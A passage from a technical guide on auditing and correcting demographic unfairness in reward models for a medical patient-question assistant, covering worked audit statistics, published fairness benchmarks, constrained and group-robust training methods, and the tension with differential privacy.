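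A difference in average scores matters when the team applies one cut-off to all prompts, while a difference in accuracy matters for best-of-N and policy training, which compare answers to the same prompt. The comparison of opinions applies to questions without a correct answer, such as whether someone near the end of life should choose comfort over further treatment.

### A worked audit

In this invented example, clinicians compare two answers to each of 500 patient questions, 400 written in the patient's first language and 100 in a second language.

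| Invented example | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of preferred answers | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Average score of rejected answers | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Average score of all answers | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 312 of 400 (78%) | 64 of 100 (64%) |

Comparing only average scores would show no difference between the groups, because swapping the scores of the two answers in a pair makes a correct ranking wrong without changing the average. The gap in accuracy also grows when the scorer has more answers to rank. If scores are independent and normally distributed, the scorer ranks the one right answer first among four candidates 58% of the time for first-language patients and 40% of the time for the others.

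The 14-point difference in accuracy has a standard error of

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 400 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 100) = 0.052,

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 24 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, so extra pairs from first-language patients would hardly narrow it. With only 25 second-language pairs and the same accuracy, the interval would run from about −5 to 33 points. That result would not show that the scorer treats the groups equally, only that the audit was too small to tell. Measuring a gap to within 5 points takes about 650 pairs from each group, and more if some patients contribute several pairs. A team that compares ten groups with each other makes 45 comparisons, and about two of them would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if the scorer treated everyone alike.

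A real gap in accuracy can still have several causes. Clinicians may agree less often about the second-language questions, so a second clinician should label a sample from each group. How people joined the dataset can also matter, as with the less-educated users in the memorisation study by Verhoeven and colleagues.

### The group-fairness benchmark

Many fairness tests change a name or pronoun in a question and check whether the result changes. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, wanted to cover groups that ask different questions. They took paper abstracts from arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, and treated the authors' fields as social groups. There were eight fields, including physics, economics and quantitative biology, with 2,000 papers each. The prompt asked for an abstract for a paper with the given title, and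 the response was the authors' own abstract. Song and colleagues assumed that these expert texts were equally good, so a fair scorer should give every field the same average. Their main measure was

normalised maximum group difference = (highest field average − lowest field average) / average of all fields.

The last column below, calculated from the published test statistics, shows how much of the variation in scores lies between fields.

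| Reward model | Rank on RewardBench | Normalised difference | Variation between fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1 | 12.5% | 16% |
| ArmoRM | 2 | 9.8% | 3% |
| GRM | 8 | 82.1% | 6% |
| FsfairX | 12 | −111.5% | 9% |
| Eurus | 16 | 39.5% | 6% |
| Tulu v2.5 | 19 | 262.9% | 14% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 22 | 110.6% | 11% |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 23 | 87.5% | 18% |

All eight models had statistically significant gaps, and at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields differed in each model. The two models that ranked highest on RewardBench had the smallest normalised differences, so Song and colleagues concluded that better reward models tend to be fairer.

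That conclusion depends on the zero point of each model's scale, which is arbitrary. If two fields average 1.0 and 2.0, the gap is 67% of the overall average. Adding 8.5 to every score changes no ranking but reduces the gap to 10%. FsfairX has a negative figure only because its average score is below zero. The share of score variation that lies between fields stays the same when a constant is added to every score. By that measure, ArmoRM still has the smallest gap, but Nemotron has the second largest.

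It is also unclear whether the gaps are unfair. Topic and group are almost the same here, since physicists write about physics. arXiv screens papers but does not peer-review them, so average quality may differ between fields. Style may differ too, and if mathematicians write shorter abstracts, a scorer that favours length will rate them lower. Most of the models favoured similar fields, which Song and colleagues interpret as systematic bias, but a shared preference for length could produce the same pattern. Every abstract also answers a different prompt, and the Bradley–Terry loss does not fix the level of scores across prompts. The benchmark is good evidence against using one cut-off for all subjects. To test for unequal errors, the team could damage each abstract in the same way, for example by reversing its main finding, and check how often the scorer rates the original higher in each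 field.

### The same text in two dialects

Paired texts remove most differences in topic and quality. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used them to test 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 preference pairs from RewardBench, nearly all in mainstream American English, and translated the prompts and both answers into the dialect using rules that its speakers had checked. One set of rules changed the grammar, and another changed spellings to reflect pronunciation. They kept the original human preferences.

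All 17 models were less accurate on the translated pairs. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one case, a patient asked for help interpreting blood test results, and the prompt was identical in both versions. The scorer gave the cautious answer a higher score when the answers were in mainstream English, but scored the one that eagerly offered to review the results higher when they were in African American Language.

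The models also gave the translated answers lower scores, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. In a stronger test, Mire and colleagues kept the prompt in African American Language and changed only the answer's dialect. Every model still scored the mainstream English answer higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. These results don't establish whether the preference is wrong. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

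Some of the effect may come from the translation rules. Reviewers gave the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural, and a scorer may penalise unnatural text in any dialect. On 2,365 pairs with human-written text, mostly from Twitter, nine models gave significantly higher scores to African American Language, six to mainstream English, and two showed no clear difference. Those texts had no prompts and looked little like chatbot answers, so this result is also inconclusive. The team could add a control with the same number of spelling changes but no dialect features. If accuracy falls as much on the control, the scorer has a general problem with unusual spelling, which still harms patients who make typing errors.

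### Higher scores and lower accuracy in other languages

A reward model can give one group higher scores but judge that group's answers less accurately. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested four reward models and four generative judges on the same prompts and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. Languages with less text on the web got higher scores. For the reward models, Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew were near the top and English was at the bottom. For the generative judges, the spread across languages was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5.

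Accuracy showed little sign of unequal scoring between languages. One Skywork model ranked 93% of the English safety pairs correctly and 87% of the Ukrainian ones. But with the same cut-off for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. It scored a poor answer to a loaded question about free speech at −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, so only the Ukrainian version passed. A higher average score therefore doesn't benefit a group if it lets more harmful answers through.

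Zhou and colleagues found that the models gave higher scores to text in languages that were less predictable to them, though this did not explain the whole effect. Giving each language its own offset closed only 61% of the gap in acceptance rates on average. The languages also differ in the spread of their scores and in how the models score particular items.

Reward models tend to be more accurate in English. *mR3* (2025) reports that existing reward models do worse in other languages, and in one test of judges that handle images and text, *Lost in Translation* (2026) found that 13 of 15 models were most accurate in English. A Ukrainian patient may therefore get answers that the reward model scores higher but ranks less reliably.

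Translated benchmarks measure little about how well a reward model fits another culture, because the questions and preferred answers stay the same. To find out whether the model suits patients in another country, the team needs questions that people there ask, and local patients and clinicians to compare the answers.

### Whose opinions a reward model rewards

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with surveys of the American public. The surveys had 493 questions with ordered answers and covered 60 groups, defined by features such as age, income and religion. For each question, Elle scored every answer option and converted the scores into shares that add up to one, by dividing e^score for each option by the total for all options. The match with a group is then

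match = average over questions of (1 − distance between the two sets of shares / largest possible distance).

The distance measures how far opinion would have to move along the scale to turn one set of shares into the other. A match of 1 means the shares are identical.

Overall agreement with people depended mainly on the model, but the order of groups from best to worst matched tended to be similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models most closely matched people from the American South with little formal education. The order was much more consistent across models for income groups (0.91) than for US citizenship (0.05).

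A scorer can closely match a group's answers without favoring the same options. Suppose a scorer gives each of four options 25%. One group answers 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and another 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%. The scorer's match is 0.83 with the divided group and 0.60 with the united one. Several such scorers would also rank the groups in the same order. Halving all of a scorer's scores would change its match too, but not which option it scores highest. An audit of opinions therefore needs a baseline scorer that rates all options equally, and should also report which option each group chose most often and which the scorer rated highest.

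Elle tested for stereotypes with two older datasets. BBQ contains questions such as which of two men, a Christian or a Muslim, planted a bomb. In half the cases the text does not say, so the right answer is that nobody can know. StereoSet offers a choice between a stereotyped sentence, one that contradicts the stereotype, and an unrelated one. The models had no common pattern, and the two tests could give conflicting results for the same model. UltraRM was among the most accurate on BBQ but favoured stereotyped sentences on StereoSet. Some other models showed no measured bias only because they could not do the task. They chose all three kinds of sentence about equally often, including unrelated ones such as "My dog wants a walk" after a description of a man from the Middle East.

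Elle also tried to change which opinions the reward models favoured by stating a person's group in the prompt, using a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a question and answer. The effects were small (0.06 to 0.15 on a standardised scale), and the models usually matched the target group better without the added text. The text made two models more likely to reward stereotypes and one less likely. Most of the models date from 2023, and current generative judges may follow such instructions better.

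### How unequal scores reach the policy

Some inequalities disappear in training. If a scorer adds one point to every answer when the patient is a man, best-of-N picks the same answer it would have picked without the point. The extra point also cancels in GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and trains on how far each score lies above or below their average. The policy changes only if the scorer ranks answers differently for different groups. Suppose it scores a warm answer half a point above a direct one for women and half a point below for men. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the warm answer by about 150 for women and divides them by about 150 for men.

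Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, give the most direct evidence that biased labels affect the policy. Language models recommended one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, to people whose names and pronouns indicated their gender. The researchers changed an increasing share of the preferences that went against the stereotype, trained reward models on the altered labels, and fine-tuned policies on the answers those reward models scored highest. With ordinary reward models, more bias in the labels led to more stereotyped job recommendations. The policies also recommended more stereotyped films, though they had been trained only on jobs. With rubric-based rewards, the share of stereotyped recommendations barely changed. The rubric could record that an answer treated men and women differently, but not which of them it favoured.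 Because the researchers varied only the labels, the experiment shows that label bias caused the change in recommendations. However, they selected answers from a fixed set and did not use reinforcement learning.

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the person's race or gender. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on pairs where the difference should not matter. The Skywork reward model they used gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt described a white person or a man.

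The researchers compared answers written for two groups by swapping words such as "she" and "he" and scoring both answers under the same prompt. Before training, the two scored about equally. After ordinary GRPO training, answers written for the group in the prompt scored higher. The policy had learned to write differently for each group in ways that raised its score. Its yes-or-no decisions also depended more on race and gender, and judge models found more differences in the substance and tone of its advice.

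The experiment does not isolate the scorer's bias as the cause. The researchers had fine-tuned the starting policy only on conversations that mention no people, and it was not very helpful, so any training that produced fuller answers could have let more differences appear. Training the same policy with a scorer that ignores race and gender would separate the two explanations.

Other work supports parts of the chain. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on women's feedback were less toxic than models fine-tuned on men's, so it matters whose opinions enter the data. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) found that the automatic rules used to reward a policy for correct answers wrongly rejected correct answers more often in some languages than in others. This difference biased the policy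 more than the average error rate did. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) train reward models under formal fairness constraints. They prove that fairness carries over from the reward model to the policy when the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference policy.

The team can check this step on its own system by taking questions where the patient's group does not affect the right advice, writing a version for each group, and collecting the policy's answers before and after training. Someone can then remove names and pronouns from the answers so that clinicians can grade them without knowing which version of the question produced them. If the grades differ more between groups after training, the scorer is a likely cause, and scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt will show whether it rewards the difference.

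## Correcting unequal scores, and the conflict with privacy

An audit can show that a scorer treats groups differently, but the team still has to decide which differences are wrong. Some are appropriate in medicine, where the best answer depends on the patient's age for a question about fever and can depend on sex for one about abdominal pain. Formal fairness criteria define precisely which differences count as unfair, but each criterion is wrong for some cases.

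### Three criteria and their limits

Suppose the team shows patients only answers that score above a cut-off.

**Demographic parity** requires the scorer to accept the same share of answers for every group. The benchmark by Song and colleagues applies this idea to average scores. Parity is the wrong requirement when answer quality differs between groups. Suppose 80 of 100 answers drafted for younger patients are safe, but only 60 of 100 for older patients, who take more drugs that can interact. A perfect scorer would accept 80 and 60. To accept 70 for each group, it would have to reject ten safe answers for younger patients and accept ten unsafe ones for older patients.

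**Equalised odds** requires that good answers be accepted at the same rate in every group, and that bad answers be too. The perfect scorer passes this test. *P2NIA* (2025), a paper on auditing models from outside, points out that the test needs true labels, which auditors often lack. If the labels came from clinicians who tended to prefer reassuring answers whenever a woman reported chest pain, a scorer that copied them would pass. Equal error rates also ignore how much harm each error does. A bad answer about fever is far more dangerous for a newborn than for a healthy adult, so the team should demand a lower error rate for newborns.

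**Counterfactual fairness** requires that an answer's score would stay the same if the patient belonged to another group. Teams usually approximate this by changing the patient's sex or age in the prompt. This requirement makes sense for a question about storing insulin, but it is wrong for "I'm 25 and have sudden pain low in my belly", because a good answer should raise the possibility of ectopic pregnancy with a woman but not with a man.

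### How FARO builds fairness into training

FARO, a method Choi and colleagues published in February 2026, adds fairness constraints to reward training. Each preference pair comes with a sensitive attribute that should not matter, such as sex, and sometimes an unrestricted attribute that may matter, such as age. For each group, FARO computes the average probability the scorer gives to the recorded preference. Training then minimises the usual loss while keeping these averages within a set tolerance of each other.

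| FARO's name for the constraint | Pairs over which groups must have equal averages |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | All pairs |
| Equalised odds | Pairs the scorer ranks correctly, and separately those it ranks wrongly |
| Counterfactual fairness | Pairs with the same value of the unrestricted attribute |

The names of FARO's fairness constraints can mislead. Its demographic parity concerns the probability given to the preferred answer, so it equalises something close to accuracy, not average scores. Its equalised odds places no limit on how often the scorer is wrong. Suppose a scorer ranks 90% of one group's pairs correctly and 60% of another's, and in both groups it gives the preferred answer an average probability of 0.8 when it is right and 0.3 when it is wrong. That scorer satisfies equalised odds but fails demographic parity, because the groups' overall averages are 0.75 and 0.60.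 The counterfactual version only requires parity among, for example, patients of the same age, and involves no causal reasoning.

FARO turns the constraints into penalties:

total loss = preference loss + sum over constraints of λ · violation.

Training then alternates between the scorer and the penalty weights λ:

1. Train the scorer with the current weights until the total loss almost stops falling.
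2. Raise λ for each violated constraint and lower it for each satisfied one, keeping it between zero and a maximum R.
3. Repeat for T rounds, then average the T trained scorers' parameters.

FARO saves computation by comparing each group with one reference group rather than comparing every pair. With ten groups, this takes 9 comparisons instead of 45. If each group is within 0.02 of the reference, any two groups are within 0.04 of each other.

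### What the certificate guarantees

Choi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the remaining violation is at most the sum of three terms. The first depends on how inexactly step 1 finds the minimum. The second is proportional to R/√T, so it shrinks with more rounds. The third is proportional to √(ln(1/δ)/n), where n is the number of pairs in the smallest group and δ is here the chance that the guarantee fails. Ignoring the unspecified constant, the third term at 95% confidence is 0.17 for 100 pairs and 0.05 for 1,000 pairs. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the smallest group has few pairs, which is also when the team most needs it.

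The proof also assumes convexity, which makes it safe to average the trained scorers. Neural networks are not convex, and even for a linear reward head on a frozen network, the average predicted probability is not a convex function of the weights. The certificate therefore does not strictly cover the language models in the experiments.

The guarantee also does not carry over to a new task. It covers only the population that supplied the training pairs, so a reward model certified on users' votes about chat responses has no guarantee when it scores answers to patients' questions.

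A scorer can also satisfy the constraint by getting worse for the group it served better. If its accuracy is 78% for one group and 64% for another, lowering the first to 64% closes the gap without helping anyone. The preference loss discourages this but does not rule it out.

### From the reward model to the policy

Choi and colleagues also argue that a fair reward model leads to a fairer policy. One of their results uses the KL penalty to limit how much unfairness can grow:

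policy's gap between groups ≤ reference policy's gap + √(2 · KL).

A gap between two rates cannot exceed 1, so the bound adds no information once the divergence reaches 0.5 nats. Even best-of-4 sampling can reach 0.64 nats.

By the main theorem on FARO, if a FARO scorer and an ordinary scorer each train a policy from the same reference with the same β, the FARO policy is at least as fair, apart from a small slack. The proof starts from the fact that a larger score gap gives a larger difference in the policy's probabilities. The next step is that a smaller disparity between groups in the scorer gives a smaller disparity in the policy. That step can fail, because an average hides how the score gaps are spread over questions. In this invented example, each group asks two questions, the reference policy writes the better and worse answers equally often, and β is 0.1.

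| Scorer | Group | Score gaps | Average predicted probability | How often the policy writes the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A | 1.0 and 1.0 | 73% | Nearly 100% |
| Ordinary | B | 0.8 and 0.8 | 69% | Nearly 100% |
| Constrained | A | 1.0 and 1.0 | 73% | Nearly 100% |
| Constrained | B | 3.2 and 0 | 73% | 75% |

The constrained scorer satisfies parity exactly, but its policy serves group B much worse. FARO may never produce such an extreme scorer, but the proof does not rule one out, so the team has to measure fairness on the policy's own answers.

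### What the experiments found

Choi and colleagues trained scorers on PRISM, using three language models with fewer than 4 billion parameters each. They then used each scorer to choose among the answers to BBQ's questions about stereotypes. These are the bias scores on the ambiguous questions (lower is better).

| Model | Original | Parity | Equalised odds | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
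| Gemma 2 | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Bias fell in all nine cases, but least under equalised odds, the weakest constraint. Accuracy on the ambiguous questions changed by −1.3 to +4.4 points. In another test, the scorers picked the best of ten answers to prompts that mention social groups. Compared with sampling answers directly, this reduced toxicity by more than half for Gemma but by less than 10% for the other models.

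Choi and colleagues compared their BBQ results with the original language model, not with a reward model trained on PRISM without constraints, so ordinary preference training may explain part of the improvement. They do not state which of PRISM's social groups they constrained. Their only measure of quality is BBQ accuracy, which is weak evidence of whether answers remain helpful. They also report results only from scoring and selecting answers, which does not test the theorem about policy training.

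BBQ differs from PRISM, so the results suggest that some of the benefit carries over to new tasks. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (Hall et al., 2025) also evaluates its model, which scores the fairness of written reasoning, on tasks outside the training data. The model's documentation excludes high-stakes decisions, which surely include medical advice, from the intended uses.

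### Other ways to correct a gap

The simplest correction, adding a constant to one group's scores, can equalise acceptance rates at a cut-off but doesn't change which responses best-of-N chooses. Choi and colleagues compared FARO with a method that adjusts the cut-offs after training, on the task of predicting employment from US census data. The parity gap was 0.037 originally, 0.026 after the adjustment and 0.007 with FARO, though the first two figures varied by more than 0.02 between runs. *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (2025) adjusts the rewards during training through an extra loss term or a coefficient. It deals mainly with bias by length and subject and includes only a simple test of social bias.

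Rebalancing gives each pair from a small group more weight. This corrects for unequal group sizes, but a model can also do badly on a group because that group's preferences are harder to learn. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) therefore shifts weight toward groups with higher losses. (The method shares the abbreviation GRPO with an unrelated reinforcement-learning algorithm.) In simplified form, each update multiplies a group's weight by e^(η · loss), where η controls how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights to add up to one. With η = 1, equal starting weights and losses of 0.5 and 0.9, the weights become 0.40 and 0.60 after one update. If the losses stay the same, the weights are 0.23 and 0.77 after three updates.

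In synthetic tests, weighting by group size helped when groups differed only in size and did nothing when they differed only in difficulty. The adaptive weights reduced the worst group's loss in both cases. Ramesh and colleagues also trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The method gave more weight to two countries that the model handled badly before preference training. If the group numbers follow the order of that list, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data. Weighting by size would have favoured China and India, where the model was doing well.

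Adaptive weighting can also favor a group whose loss is high because its members disagree with each other. If they split 55 to 45 on every pair, the group's loss never drops below 0.69, compared with 0.33 for a group that splits 90 to 10. The divided group keeps gaining weight even when more training can't improve the scorer's predictions for it. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that concentrating on the worst group can reduce average performance, and they offer a setting that controls this trade-off.

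### One scorer or several

A single scorer cannot satisfy two groups that want opposite answers to the same question, however their votes are weighted, unless its input identifies which group is asking. Suppose 90% of a majority prefers comfort care near the end of life, only 10% of a minority does, and the majority casts ten times as many votes. Then 83% of all votes favour comfort care, so the scorer gives it a lead of about 1.6 and best-of-N chooses it for everyone.

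In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove that such a mismatch grows as a group becomes smaller and its preferences more distinctive. They had GPT-4 play two groups of annotators with conflicting preferences, then trained a single reward model on different mixtures of their votes. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Accuracy on a test with the same mixture |
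|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

An ordinary held-out test would give both the fairest and the least fair scorer about 69%, hiding the difference in fairness. *MixDPO* (2026) found a similar problem in human votes from PRISM and Community Alignment, where the averages overstated the predicted leads of preferred answers for education groups with few comparisons.

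MaxMin-RLHF replaces the single scorer with one per group. It assigns each annotator to the scorer that best predicts their votes, retrains the scorers and repeats, so annotators don't have to say which group they belong to. In the experiment, it had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. It then trains one policy, always aiming to improve the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest. Compared with a single scorer trained on evenly split votes, which is the fairest baseline, MaxMin raised the win rate from 52% to 60% for one simulated group, but by 3 points or less for the other five. With only 50 test prompts, the smaller gains could be due to chance.

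Comparing rewards across groups is an unreliable way to find the worst-served group. The overall level of each scorer's scores is arbitrary, so a group can look well served merely because its scorer gives high scores. It would be better to compare how often each group prefers the policy's answer to one from a fixed baseline.

Separate scorers also need enough votes from each group. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated a small MaxMin experiment with fewer minority votes and found that the method needed a minority share of about 20% to approach parity. Their alternative trains a shared layer on everyone's votes and gives each group its own small head. They report win rates up to 20% higher than MaxMin's. In federated training, *APPA* (2026) found that always following the worst-off group made the groups more equal but left that group worse off than it was under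 weights that adapted to each group's results. *MPO* (2025) reports that training with several reward models takes a lot of computation and is unstable, and proposes combining preferences after training instead.

A single scorer is better when the right answer does not depend on values. The safe dose of a drug is the same whatever a patient believes, so everyone's comparisons help train the scorer to identify it. A scorer trained only on a group that supplies a tenth of the comparisons has about three times the statistical error of one trained on all of them. Assigning scorers by religion or ethnicity also assumes that people want what their group tends to want.

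Using several scorers makes sense when groups consistently disagree about values. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that averaging is an unfair procedure in such cases, because a group's influence depends on its size. In its controlled experiment, learning the rewards separately narrowed the gaps between groups and improved accuracy. The patient-question project could use one scorer for correctness and safety, and separate heads only for matters such as the choice between comfort and further treatment. Patients would choose the head by saying what matters to them.

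### Why privacy noise can cost small groups more

Protecting patients' privacy can widen the gaps that these methods try to close. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov appear to have been the first to show this, in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019). They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, using only 500 examples of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit.

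| Training | Accuracy on 2, a common digit | Accuracy on 8, the rare digit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 97% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 6.2 | 98% | 77% |

Clipping the gradients without noise, or adding noise without clipping, left accuracy on the rare digit, 8, at 93%. Most of the accuracy loss came from combining the two. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, and the network performed poorly on them, so their gradients were long. Late in training, the average length was about 110 for the 8s and 11 for common digits. Clipping at length 1 shortened the 8s' gradients by over 99%, and the noise was about as large as what remained.

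They found the same pattern in text, where a private model that judged the sentiment of tweets lost much more accuracy on African American English than on standard English. Only 1,000 of its 61,000 training tweets were in African American English. *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?* (Islam, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that private fine-tuning of language models can increase bias against protected groups, and that the size of the increase also depends on the dataset.

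DP-SGD does not always harm small groups more than large ones. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) found no consistent extra loss for the minority on two tabular datasets. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) describes earlier work which suggests that some of the harm came from reusing settings tuned for non-private training. When the settings were tuned for DP-SGD, the unequal effect did not necessarily appear, but tuning on private data uses up privacy budget. A theoretical analysis, *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), attributes unequal losses to clipping, data imbalance and differences in how strongly each group's features stand out, so group size alone does not predict the harm.

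The same people may also get less privacy. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) calculated a separate ε for each training example. In a test on photographs of faces, the racial group with the lowest accuracy had an average ε 35% higher than that of the group with the highest accuracy.

No known study measures these unequal effects in private preference training. Jiang and colleagues do not mention group effects among their directions for future work, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists privacy and fairness as separate open problems. The mechanism should still apply to a reward model trained with DP-SGD. Randomised response flips every vote with the same probability, but the lost information matters more for a small group because it starts with fewer votes. At ε = 1, a group's 400 randomised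 votes are about as informative as 85 unaltered ones, and 100 are about as informative as 21.

Fairness corrections are hard to combine with DP-SGD. If the team multiplies a rare patient's gradient by five before clipping, the clipping cancels the increase. If it multiplies after clipping, that patient can change the model five times as much, and maintaining the privacy guarantee requires more noise. The same problem affects Ramesh and colleagues' weights and FARO's penalties. Both also depend on group losses or averages computed from private records, which the privacy accounting has to cover. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) identifies a related research gap, the effect of common fairness methods on the leakage of each subgroup's data.

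Some designs avoid part of the conflict. Training only a reward head on scaled representations makes clipping harmless, so small groups lose signal only to the noise. PATE instead trains many models on separate parts of the private data and uses their noisy vote to label public examples. *SoK* (2023), a survey, reports that PATE had less unequal effects across groups than DP-SGD at similar privacy levels. For the patient-question scorer, the models could vote on pairs of answers to published questions.

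### Auditing without a list of who belongs to which group

To measure a gap in scores between groups, the team needs to know which group each patient belongs to, but privacy rules may prevent it from holding that information. Some audits can do without it, because clinicians can write matched questions for invented patients, and the team can tell the language of a real question from its text. For other attributes, the team needs a source of group information.

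Patients can volunteer their sensitive attributes in an optional survey, separate from the questions they ask. Those who respond may differ from those who don't, so the team should compare respondents' questions with everyone else's. Guessing the attribute from a name or address covers more people, but *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) warns of bias and legal concerns. Wrong guesses also make real gaps look smaller. If the guess is wrong for 20% of the people in each of two equally large groups, a true gap of 14 points appears as about 8.

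*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn combines a small set of survey answers with estimates of race or ethnicity from surname and location for its US members. The calculation uses secure two-party computation, which lets two parties obtain a joint result without revealing their data to each other. Differential privacy protects the published statistics.

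Computing statistics privately reduces accuracy much less than training a model privately. Suppose each patient contributes one pair, and the audit publishes only the numbers of correct and incorrect rankings in each group, with noise added for ε = 1. For 100 second-language patients and an accuracy of 64%, the noise adds about 1 percentage point of uncertainty, compared with about 5 from the limited sample. Each repeat audit of the same patients increases the total privacy loss.

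A trusted auditor, such as a hospital's statistics office, could hold the group labels instead. The team would send the auditor a code for each patient and whether the scorer ranked the pair correctly, and the auditor would return noisy totals. *Beyond Internal Data* notes that such third-party data is hard to access in practice, so the team should arrange access before collecting any questions.

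### An order of decisions for the patient-question scorer

1. **Decide which differences are legitimate.** For each type of question, clinicians list the attributes that may change the right answer, before they see any audit. For this scorer, a sensible target is equal accuracy across languages and a stricter limit on unsafe answers about newborns.
2. **Choose how many scorers to train.** Use one for correctness and safety, and add separate heads only where patients' values differ and each view has enough votes.
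3. **Recruit more patients from small groups.** Extra people strengthen a group's signal without giving any one person more influence, so this correction is compatible with DP-SGD. Reserve some of them for the audit.
4. **Arrange the group labels.** Ask for them separately, with consent for auditing only, and let the auditor keep them.
5. **Find out what causes any gap.** Compare each group's accuracy with and without privacy noise, and never release the version without noise. If the gap appears only with noise, train fewer weights, use larger batches or recruit more patients. If it appears in both versions, examine the labels and the training pairs.
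6. **Add a fairness constraint or adaptive weights only if a gap remains.** Include them in the privacy accounting, and reject any version that closes the gap by serving the other group worse.
7. **Audit the answers patients will receive.** Repeat the audit whenever the questions, the policy or the scorer changes. Until the scorer is accurate enough for a group, a clinician should choose the answers to that group's questions.
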